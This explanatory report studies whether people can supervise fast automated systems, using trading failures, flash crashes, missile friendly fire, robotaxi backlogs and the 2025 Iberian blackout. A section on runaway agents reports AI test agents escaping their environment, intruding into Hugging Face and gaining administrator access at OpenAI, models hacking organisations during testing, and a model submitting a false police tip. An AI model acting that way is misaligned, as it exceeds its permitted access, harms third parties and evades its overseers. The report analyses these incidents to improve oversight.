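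From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million executions, or completed trades, in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. Spread over 2,700 seconds, that is

- 4,000,000 ÷ 2,700 ≈ 1,480 executions per second
- $460,000,000 ÷ 2,700 ≈ $170,000 per second

These are averages, and the rate may have varied a lot. Knight didn't know its final loss until it had dealt with the shares, so the second figure spreads the eventual loss over the time the router took to cause it.

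This is a clear case of machine tempo, where consequential actions happen too fast for a person to assess each one before the next. But 45 minutes is long enough for a person to notice a problem, and senior staff did. When the market opened, they saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and didn't show each account's limit. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so some of its figures were wrong.

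The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop the orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. These positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic limit of $2 million would have tripped in less than a second.

Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. They had reason to suspect the new release, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The fault was on the one server that hadn't received it. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag switched on the old function on the other seven too. Like the operators at Three Mile Island who cut back the emergency pumps, the staff made things worse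 by acting on a wrong explanation.

They had also missed an early warning. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and described an error with the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost 90 minutes to fix the server before it could do any damage.

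The speed of trading made each minute expensive, but the loss also grew because the trading went on for 45 minutes. At the average rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The SEC found that Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff tried to diagnose the problem first. To find the cause, they had to know the history of a function that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier, whereas to disconnect the router they only had to know that it was making trades nobody had ordered. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

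### Price swings that last less than a second

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes that lasted less than 1.5 seconds, too short for anyone to step in. They counted an event if the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, and by more than 0.8% in total. They found 18,520 events, or at least 12 per trading day across all the shares, including one crash that took 25 milliseconds.

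The team compared these durations with human reaction times. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that their king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need at least a second to notice something and respond. The sizes of price events longer than a second followed a power law, in which larger moves are steadily rarer. The pattern broke down when the team included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. They concluded that below roughly these durations, only machines influence prices. A revised version of the paper appeared in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*.

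Their explanation is that fast programs crowd into the same strategies. In their model, N traders choose among 2^(m+1) strategies, where m is the number of recent price movements a strategy uses. Very fast programs have to be simple, so m is small and there are few strategies to choose from. When strategies outnumber traders, the traders' choices mostly cancel out, and price swings grow roughly with the square root of N. When traders outnumber strategies, many of them buy or sell together, and the swings grow with N. A market with 100 times as many traders would then have swings 100 times as large, instead of 10 times.

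Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single market order produced the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the mini flash crashes they examined. A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at the best price available. A big one can use up all the good offers within milliseconds and then be filled at much worse prices. A person could have placed such an order, so a very short crash doesn't prove that machines were reacting to one another.

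This weakens the claim about an all-machine market, but it makes little difference to whether people can intervene, because a 25-millisecond crash is over before anyone can see it, whatever started it. A trader would need much longer than the grandmaster's 650 milliseconds, because the grandmaster is already studying the board, while the trader would have to work out why the price had fallen. People can repair some of the damage afterwards, but the price often doesn't fully recover by itself. Braun and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of prices recovered completely within the next 100 trades.

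### One minute to identify an aircraft

People can also have enough time to act on a machine's output but too little to check it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

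According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They checked for the signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Their battery also lacked the communications links to compare its radar picture with those of other units. The inquiry thought that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

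A minute was enough time for the crew to press a button or leave it alone. If the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. But they faced that deadline only if the machine had classified the object correctly, which was what they needed to check.

In the F/A-18 case, it isn't clear that anyone chose to fire. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes an officer who responded to an apparent missile by ordering the launchers made ready. A Patriot battery was in automatic mode, so this allowed it to fire by itself. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot worked largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. The board accepted that a heavy missile attack might require this much automation, but wanted operators to have more control. In 2003 there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft,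 so a system built for the fastest possible attack gave people less time than the situation usually required.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

More warning helps a person only if what they learn stays true for long enough to be useful. A simple model illustrates this. It is a made-up example, not a result from research. Suppose that a person learns *a* new facts per second about a process, and that each known fact has the same chance *s* of going out of date each second. If the person currently knows K facts, they gain *a* and lose *s* × K every second. Their knowledge stops growing when the two are equal, which happens at

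K = a ÷ s

A person who starts out knowing nothing has this many current facts after *t* seconds:

K(t) = (a ÷ s) × (1 − e^(−s × t))

Learning one fact every two seconds, so that *a* is 0.5, gives the following results.

| How often each fact changes, on average | Current facts the person ends up with | Time to reach 90% of that number |
|---|---|---|
| Once a minute | 30 | 138 s |
| Every 10 seconds | 5 | 23 s |
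| Every second | 0.5 | 2.3 s |

In the bottom row, the person gets close to the maximum of half a current fact in just over two seconds, so watching for longer doesn't help. Someone who needs five current facts to choose a safe action will never have them, so a takeover request an hour in advance would be no better than one a few seconds in advance.

This differs from the driving experiments, where people typically needed several seconds to understand the traffic but did manage to. None of the cars in Lu and colleagues' clips changed lanes or braked, so once a viewer had found a car's lane, that knowledge stayed correct until the clip ended.

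The model leaves out prediction, which is one of the main ways people keep up. An air traffic controller who knows an aircraft's speed and heading can work out where it will be in 30 seconds without looking again, because speed and heading don't change constantly as position does. The model also gives all facts equal weight, whereas an experienced person checks the important ones more often. It should therefore be most accurate for processes in which changes are hard to predict and every detail matters.

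Some displays may be slower than the process they show. *To slow, or not to slow* (2017) plots half a second of trading in shares of the Canadian oil company Suncor. Exchanges recorded the trades at different moments, but groups of trades reached the system-wide report at the same time. Even someone who could read that report instantly would see a jump instead of a sequence of trades.

A better display can raise *a* by summarising, but only so far. To keep track of 30 facts that each last one second, a person would have to learn 30 facts every second, 60 times the rate assumed here. Looking for facts that last longer is usually more promising. At Knight, the latest trade was out of date in less than a millisecond, but it remained true for 45 minutes that the router was sending orders no customer had placed. A person could know that without following 4 million trades. A person can supervise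 a very fast process in this limited way if somebody has worked out beforehand which slow-changing fact should make them stop it.

### More requests than people can answer

A person can also fall behind when each machine is slow enough to follow but there are too many of them. Robotics researchers use a formula, developed in the early 2000s, for the number of machines that one person can look after, known as fan-out:

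fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person has to spend on it before leaving it alone again. Suppose a delivery robot can run for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help. While it runs, the person can help three other robots for 20 seconds each and return just in time, so one person can manage four robots.

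This only works if the robots ask for help in perfect rotation. The person has no spare time, and a single request that comes early or takes too long delays all the others. Queueing theory has a standard formula for what happens when requests come at random from a large fleet and the time to answer each one also varies randomly. If *u* is the share of the time that a worker is busy, then

average wait = interaction time × u ÷ (1 − u)

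If requests take 20 seconds on average, machines wait an average of 20 seconds for a worker who is busy half the time, 80 seconds for one who is busy 80% of the time, and more than six minutes for one who is busy 95% of the time. The wait grows without limit as the worker's busy time approaches 100%, the level assumed in the fan-out formula.

The basic formula also leaves out the time a person needs to understand a robot's situation before helping it. If that takes 10 seconds per robot, each interaction lasts 30 seconds instead of 20, and the fan-out falls from four to three. In a 2008 simulation, Cummings and Mitchell found that accounting for waiting times cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67%. Loss of situation awareness caused most of the waiting.

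Fan-out is also based on the assumption that machines have trouble independently of one another. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars had to wait for an answer and added to the traffic jams.

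A hypothetical example, which doesn't use Waymo's own numbers, shows how suddenly this can happen. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once an hour, and 20 workers take 30 seconds per answer. The workers can answer 40 requests a minute and get only about 17. Then the power fails, and each moving car starts to ask every 10 minutes. At first 100 requests arrive each minute, so the queue grows by 60 cars a minute. It stops growing only when about 600 cars are stopped and waiting, because the 400 still moving make 40 requests a minute. By then, each car has to wait about 15 minutes for an answer, even though the workers are as fast as before.

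Hiring enough people for such a surge would mean leaving most of them idle on ordinary days. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they could operate more often without a human check, a precaution the company had introduced when its fleet was smaller. This is a sensible fix for the backlog, but it removes some human checks when the roads are unusually confusing.

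Other events have since disrupted many of the cars at once. Dozens became stranded in San Francisco's Presidio park after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Heavy traffic seems to have started that jam, so it isn't evidence that remote workers were overloaded. In November, Waymo paused its service in the city after several cars couldn't get through flooded streets and blocked traffic, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). A storm or a public holiday can affect a whole fleet, so staffing should be based on the number of people needed on the worst day.

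Davenport (2026), who writes about business technology, argues in the newsletter post *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that a person can stay in the loop with only a small group of AI agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". He thinks no person or group of people could keep track of everything a larger number of agents was doing. He wants to outlaw large swarms, and says that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

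Davenport gives his number as a judgement, without citing an experiment. The fan-out formula shows why no single number can be right. If it takes five minutes to check an agent's work, one person can look after ten agents only if each can safely run alone for 45 minutes. An agent that sorts old photographs might be safe for that long, but one that can change a company's live database might not. A group of people could also divide up a large number of agents that work separately.

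His argument is stronger when agents work together, because someone who understands each agent's work may still miss what the agents are doing jointly. The formula also assumes that somebody knows when a machine needs attention, but an agent can start doing the wrong thing without alerting anyone. A company could require agents to ask permission for everything, but people who have to approve a constant stream of requests tend to stop reading them.

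### How long it took to notice runaway agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Early reports emphasized how fast the agents acted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

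The 17,600 actions took four and a half days. The first recovered action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to Hugging Face's timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The shorter figure covers only the time the agents spent inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face later corrected its wording on this point, as Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

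The agents' recorded actions spanned 387,960 seconds, an average of one every 22 seconds. If all the actions had fallen within two and a half days, the average gap would have been 12 seconds. The agents were busiest on 11 July, when they took 7,677 actions according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, or one every 11 seconds on average. Knight's router completed trades at about 33,000 times the rate at which the agents acted.

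These averages don't show bursts, and they include only the actions that investigators could recover. Even 22 seconds is probably too short for one person to judge what a command is for. But if an analyst needed a minute per action, three analysts on duty at all times could have reviewed every one. They would have had to know which actions to look at, though, and for most of that time nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to review.

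OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's timeline give these dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after its agents cause an outage |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access after OpenAI's repairs |
| 9 July | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
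| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI therefore recognised its part in the intrusion nine days after its agents entered Hugging Face and a week after Hugging Face shut them out. On 17 July it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The delay also gave the agents time to turn back to OpenAI's internal networks after 13 July, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

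It is hard to give a single detection time because different people knew different things. The team that saw the unauthorised internet use in late May had part of the evidence about eight weeks before OpenAI made the connection. The leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know how significant those observations were. An alert in June also failed to stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. As with Knight's 97 emails, the delay continues when a warning reaches someone who doesn't understand it or can't act on it.

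Speed still mattered somewhat. If the agents had worked at a tenth of the pace, OpenAI's alert would have come before they reached Hugging Face. But slow detection was the bigger problem, at least for protecting Hugging Face, because the agents took two days and almost 5,000 recorded actions to get there, and people can ordinarily respond within a day or two.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner than OpenAI did, but it still took about two and a half days to cut off the agents, which had spread through its systems over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had improved its alerts so that a serious one now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It also used AI to analyse the attack records in hours, which it said would normally take days, but this analysis could only start once somebody knew there had been an attack.

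Other incidents have gone unnoticed for longer. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests, and that the earliest incidents dated from April. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the organisations said they hadn't detected the activity.

In another case, the model took only one harmful action. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, as CBS News reports in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. The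 site had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. A person could have read the tip in under a minute, and limiting the model to one action a day would not have prevented it.

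## Halting or slowing a process so that a person can take over

A person doesn't have to keep up with a fast process if the process can be paused. A car that brakes to a stop when its driver doesn't respond is meant to reach a safe hold, a state in which a process can wait without serious harm while someone works out what to do. A hold gives people more time to act before harm becomes irreversible. Financial markets and power grids both have automatic protection that acts long before a person could. Market protection seems to have helped in a share price crash in 2010, but grid protection failed to prevent a blackout in 2025.

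### A five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as fast. Much of the early selling was in E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index and trade on a CME Group exchange. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, published their joint findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

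FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises those findings. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts. Over the same period, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 in total, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000. Short-term traders had to absorb the rest.

The fall then became self-reinforcing because it triggered stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. CME's executive chairman described the sequence to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010). When the index future fell to 1,062 points, it triggered a stop order for 150 contracts. Filling that order pushed the price down and triggered more stop orders, which took it to 1,059. Another order for 150 contracts took it to 1,056, where more stop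 orders were set. According to an account on the SEC's website, the last 6 points of the fall took 5 milliseconds.

CME's system was designed to interrupt such chains. If stop orders were about to move this contract's price by more than 6 points (about half a percent), the system stopped matching orders for five seconds. Traders could still cancel orders or place new ones at a stated price. The pause began at 2:45:28. When trading resumed, the price was 1,056.75, and it rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

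CME Group (2010) credited the pause with the recovery. That is plausible, because the pause broke the chain of stop orders and gave buyers time to come in. But CME had an interest in saying so, and the price might have turned anyway. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the market recovered without anyone stopping the program.

Nobody diagnosed the crash during the five-second pause. A trader could have noticed the pause and cancelled an order, but many of the new orders probably came from other programs. The episode is fairly good evidence that a short halt can interrupt machines that are reacting to each other, but much weaker evidence that it lets people take over.

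Shares had no equivalent pause. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling shares, but other exchanges carried on and orders went to them. New York slowed trading in the consulting company Accenture, and 104 seconds later its shares traded at one cent. Inconsistent rules, which Duffy blames for such falls, can't fully explain them, because by his own figures shares in the manufacturer 3M hit their low almost five minutes before New York slowed them. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

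### Price bands and market-wide halts

In June 2010, the SEC approved trading halts that applied on every US exchange at once. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). A halt began only after trades had happened at bad prices.

US exchanges have since replaced it with price bands, which block such trades in advance. For most large companies, the band normally extends 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If sellers' lowest offer stays at the bottom of the band for 15 seconds, or buyers' highest bid stays at the top, trading in the share stops for five minutes. Trading then restarts with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at a single price.

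Other rules halt the whole market. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again at 13%. These two halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The market-wide rules in force in 2010 did not stop the flash crash. According to Duffy, the Dow Jones index fell just under 10% at a time of day when only a 20% fall would have triggered a halt.

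Futures exchanges also use shorter pauses. Outside US trading hours, a move of 3.5% within an hour stops S&P 500 futures for two minutes, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The CFTC (2011) counted 77 of CME's brief stop-order pauses in 2010, only eight in share-index contracts. An exchange can pause trading that often if each pause lasts only a few seconds.

The longer halts are more useful to people. In 15 minutes, a risk manager can check the news, phone a client and switch off a program. That is rarely enough time to explain a crash, but it may be enough to decide whether to keep trading.

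### How an approaching halt can speed up selling

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold that triggers the halt seems to pull the price towards it. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues used a mathematical model to show how the prospect of a halt can make prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

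In January 2016, a new rule in China stopped trading for 15 minutes when a major share index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. On the first day, the index fell 5%, reopened and reached 7% within minutes. The same thing happened three days later, when the whole session lasted less than half an hour. The authorities then suspended the rule. US exchanges had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, when they used a market-wide halt for the first time. After trading reopened, the Dow fell another 200 points in under half an hour, which closed the market for the day.

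These cases fit the magnet effect but don't prove it, because prices were already falling and might have dropped as fast without the halts. There is also evidence against the effect. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish stock exchange, where reaching a price limit led to a short auction. In March 2020, the S&P 500 fell far enough to trigger the 7% halt on four days but never fell 13%.

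The risk is probably greatest when thresholds are close together and traders fear they won't be able to sell at all. China's thresholds were two percentage points apart, while the first two US thresholds are six points apart. A halt that ends in an orderly auction also gives traders less reason to rush.

### Twenty-seven seconds to lose a grid

Power grid protection works at several speeds. Relays disconnect equipment in fractions of a second. Automatic reserves start to correct an imbalance within 30 seconds, and operators bring in manual reserves over 15 to 30 minutes, according to scatalan's blog post *2025-April-28*.

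On 28 April 2025, all of these layers together failed to keep the mainland grids of Spain and Portugal running. The times below come from the association of European grid operators (ENTSO-E, 2025), its later *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and the Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A*.

| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 and 12:19 | Power and voltage start to swing, and operators act to calm them |
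| 12:26 | Spain's grid operator schedules an extra power plant, which needs 90 minutes to start |
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:17 | Another 1,655 megawatts disconnect |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses |
| 12:44 | The first line from France is live again |
| About 22:30 | About half of Spanish demand has power |
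| 07:00 the next day | 99.95% of Spanish supply is back |

Spain's electricity supply collapsed 27 seconds after the first large disconnection, and restoring almost all of it took more than 18 hours, about 2,500 times as long. The halfway point of the restoration is uncertain, because the government's report also places it after 23:32.

The cause was high voltage. Many generators absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work and tends to raise the voltage when too much builds up. When the voltage rose, generators disconnected to avoid damage. The reactive power they had been absorbing then stayed on the grid, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Although disconnecting was a safe hold for each power plant, the combined disconnections brought down the grid.

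Operators had about half an hour of warning, but mostly of a different problem, the swings, which they calmed by following an agreed procedure. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that the same measures raised the voltage. Operators could lower it by connecting shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but they had to switch these by hand. They connected five between 12:26 and 12:28. By 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest.

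In the timing test, action was too slow even when operators knew what they wanted to do. They had scheduled the extra plant seven minutes before the collapse, but it needed 90 minutes to start, and better situation awareness could not have made it start sooner.

The last automatic defence acted fast enough but was designed for a different kind of failure. When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls below the normal 50 hertz, so automatic systems disconnect some demand to restore the balance. In Spain they disconnected 2,037 megawatts of hydroelectric pumps and then customers in six steps. The frequency fell past all six thresholds in 1.4 seconds. Because the main problem was high voltage, the government's report says disconnecting customers may have made it worse.

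Faster automatic control might have prevented the blackout. Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) describes simulations in which the grid survived if conventional power plants absorbed more reactive power. Red Eléctrica runs the Spanish grid and argues in the article that it was not at fault, but it says panel members from outside the company ran these simulations. It has since introduced a voltage-control service that covers 12.5 gigawatts of generation.

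### Eighteen hours to restore it

Once the grid was down, people could set the pace of restoring it. They built islands of working grid around the links to France and Morocco and around hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power (black start). They added generation and customers to each island in blocks, and joined islands once they were stable. Red Eléctrica says its teams carried out more than 7,000 remote switching operations. If they did all of these before the Spanish transmission grid was fully restored at about 04:00, they averaged one every eight seconds across several teams.

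Mistakes and failures delayed the restoration but didn't cause another total blackout. The southern island lost its supply from Morocco at 14:34 and had to start over. Several Spanish plants required to provide a black start couldn't run stably until power arrived from elsewhere. In Portugal, two plants managed a black start only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier attempts failed. Some substations didn't respond to remote commands, so crews had to travel to them, and communication problems also slowed the work.

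The operators did all this without knowing what had caused the blackout. ENTSO-E's 49-member panel met 16 times and published its final report almost 11 months later, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026). To restore the grid, operators needed to know which lines were live, which plants could run and how much demand each island could carry. They could leave the cause for later if they kept a larger safety margin in the meantime.

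Red Eléctrica did that by running more plants that could control voltage and making solar plants change their output more gradually. One company compared voltages before and after the blackout for the government's committee and found that they were steadier afterwards, even with the same amount of solar power. Other companies may also have changed their behaviour, so the extra caution may not explain all of the improvement.

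### Conditions for useful re-entry

With an automatic hold, the timing test splits into two. First, the process has to reach the hold before harm becomes irreversible:

automatic detection + time to reach the hold ≤ time until harm becomes irreversible

Then the person has to act before the hold itself causes serious harm:

human detection + recovery + decision + action ≤ time the process can safely wait

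Human re-entry is useful only if four conditions hold:

- A safe hold exists and lasts long enough for the person to understand the situation and act.
- The process enters the hold without waiting for a person. Otherwise human detection and decision time go back into the first test.
- Reliable records let the person work out the current state. Without them, recovery time may have no upper limit, as the captain of Air France 447 found.
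- Work resumes at a pace the person can manage. Otherwise they are soon out of the loop again.

The table applies these conditions to three systems. The hospital is hypothetical and uses a program to assign appointments, beds and operating theatres.

| Condition | Trading system | Aircraft in flight | Hospital scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe hold | Cancel open orders and send no more | Keep a safe nose angle and engine power | Keep the last confirmed schedule, with staff placing urgent patients |
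| Automatic trigger | A limit on losses or positions | Partly available: a fault may switch off the automation that could hold the aircraft steady | A limit on changes per hour, or a double-booked theatre |
| Records needed | Positions, unfilled orders and recent program changes | Valid instruments and a short history of the flight | A current patient list that staff can read without the program |
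| Manageable return | Small orders first | One automatic function at a time | One department at a time |

The trading system comes closest to meeting all four conditions. An automatic limit could have stopped Knight Capital's trading almost at once. Stopping keeps a faulty program from buying more shares, though the firm still bears the risk of those it already holds.

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so the closest thing to a pause is steady flight. Most of the crews that investigators compared with Air France 447's maintained it by flying manually. This can work for many minutes at cruising altitude, but there may be no time for it close to the ground.

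In a hospital, the safe waiting time differs from patient to patient. A knee replacement can usually wait a day, but freezing the whole schedule would be dangerous for someone with a ruptured appendix unless staff could still book emergencies.

Failures of electronic health records suggest that hospitals often lack a working fallback. Larsen, Fong and colleagues (2018) analysed 76 reports of safety problems during such failures. In 46% of them, staff had not followed the backup procedure or the hospital didn't have one. Staff rarely file safety reports when things go well, so the 46% figure doesn't show how often backup procedures fail.

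### When waiting does harm

Waiting can itself cause problems. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 US shares and funds. The halts were meant to calm trading, but they made some funds harder to value because traders couldn't see reliable prices for the shares those funds held.

A simple made-up model shows how long it is worth waiting. Suppose each minute of waiting costs *c*, and a wrong decision would cost *W*. A person who acts at once is sure to get it wrong, but the chance of error falls as they study the problem, at a rate set by a learning time *T*. The expected cost of waiting *t* minutes is then

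c × t + W × e^(−t ÷ T)

The cost is lowest when one more minute of waiting costs as much as it saves, which gives

t = T × ln(W ÷ (c × T))

If a wrong decision costs $1 million and the learning time is 10 minutes, the best wait is 23 minutes when waiting costs $10,000 a minute, and 7 minutes when it costs $50,000 a minute. At $100,000 a minute, waiting has no benefit, and designers need a better way to hold the process or an automatic response that doesn't depend on a person's diagnosis.

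The model assumes that people keep learning while they wait, which the operators at Three Mile Island barely did until a newcomer joined them.

### Triggers, records and rivals

Designers can set a trigger only for something they have thought to measure. Spain's automatic systems monitored frequency and disconnected customers as planned, but voltage caused the damage. A trigger based on harm can catch more kinds of failure than one based on a particular cause. Knight's position limit would have worked even if no one had predicted that an old function would be reactivated. Such limits still miss slow or hidden harm, and strict ones cause false alarms. Many false alarms are acceptable if each causes only a five-second pause, but not if each shuts down a power grid.

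Records can be too large to read during an emergency. The first official report on the flash crash drew on data for 19 billion traded shares and on the best prices for over 7,800 securities in every millisecond of the day, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. Over a trading day of six and a half hours, that is more than 180 billion price snapshots for each exchange that quoted every security. The investigation of the Iberian blackout involved over 300 gigabytes of data and more than 75 experts, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*.

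A person who is taking over usually needs a much shorter list of facts than investigators need to find a cause. At a trading firm, the list might include current positions, unfilled orders and what changed that morning. Somebody has to decide on the list beforehand and check that it stays accurate when the main system fails.

Missing records may be a bigger problem than long ones. Gouverneur (2025) says in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that the panel had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies, and that some information was still missing six months after the blackout.

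Competition can also defeat a hold. In 2010, when one exchange slowed trading, orders moved to exchanges that didn't. A company that pauses alone may likewise lose business while the risky activity continues elsewhere. US regulators dealt with this by making halts apply on all exchanges. This requires an authority that can bind every competitor, which is much harder to arrange across borders. A company can still have good reason to pause alone if, like Knight, it would bear most of the loss itself.

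### Returning tasks in stages

Spain's grid operators reconnected customers in blocks, and stock exchanges restart trading in a halted share with an auction. Both methods limit how much can go wrong at each step and let people check the result before continuing.

Briefly returning a task to a person before anything fails can help them notice later failures. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people do two flying tasks by hand while automation handled the engines. Everyone was poor at noticing when the automation failed. Some participants then did the engine task themselves for 10 minutes before it was automated again. Afterwards, they caught significantly more failures than participants whose engine task had stayed automated throughout.

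This is one of the more encouraging results on human supervision, because a short remedy made people better at the job they had been neglecting. However, the automation in the experiment failed far more often than an airliner's does, and the experiment tested only whether people noticed failures, not whether they could handle them.

When people take back control in stages, they can lose track of which tasks are theirs. For example, a pilot might steer an aircraft along its previous flight path while the automation still sets engine power. Each stage therefore needs a clear boundary, and people should be able to stay in it until they are ready for the next.

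### Rehearsing manual operation

The best measured support for regular practice comes from flying. In 2010, Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues tested airline pilots and found that how well they controlled the aircraft manually was related to their recent experience of flying by hand. The researchers didn't assign pilots to practise, so more skilled pilots may have chosen to fly by hand more often.

The evidence from power grids is less direct. Red Eléctrica trains operators on a simulator for events such as a blackout, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain credited this training with the quick recovery. The expert's opinion is informed, but nobody has compared the recovery with one led by untrained operators.

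The failed black starts are better evidence of what rehearsals need to include. ENTSO-E's recommendations cover black-start testing and communications as well as reconnecting customers. An operator who knows every step of a recovery plan can still lose hours because a power plant won't start or a substation doesn't respond, so a useful rehearsal has to test both the equipment and the people.
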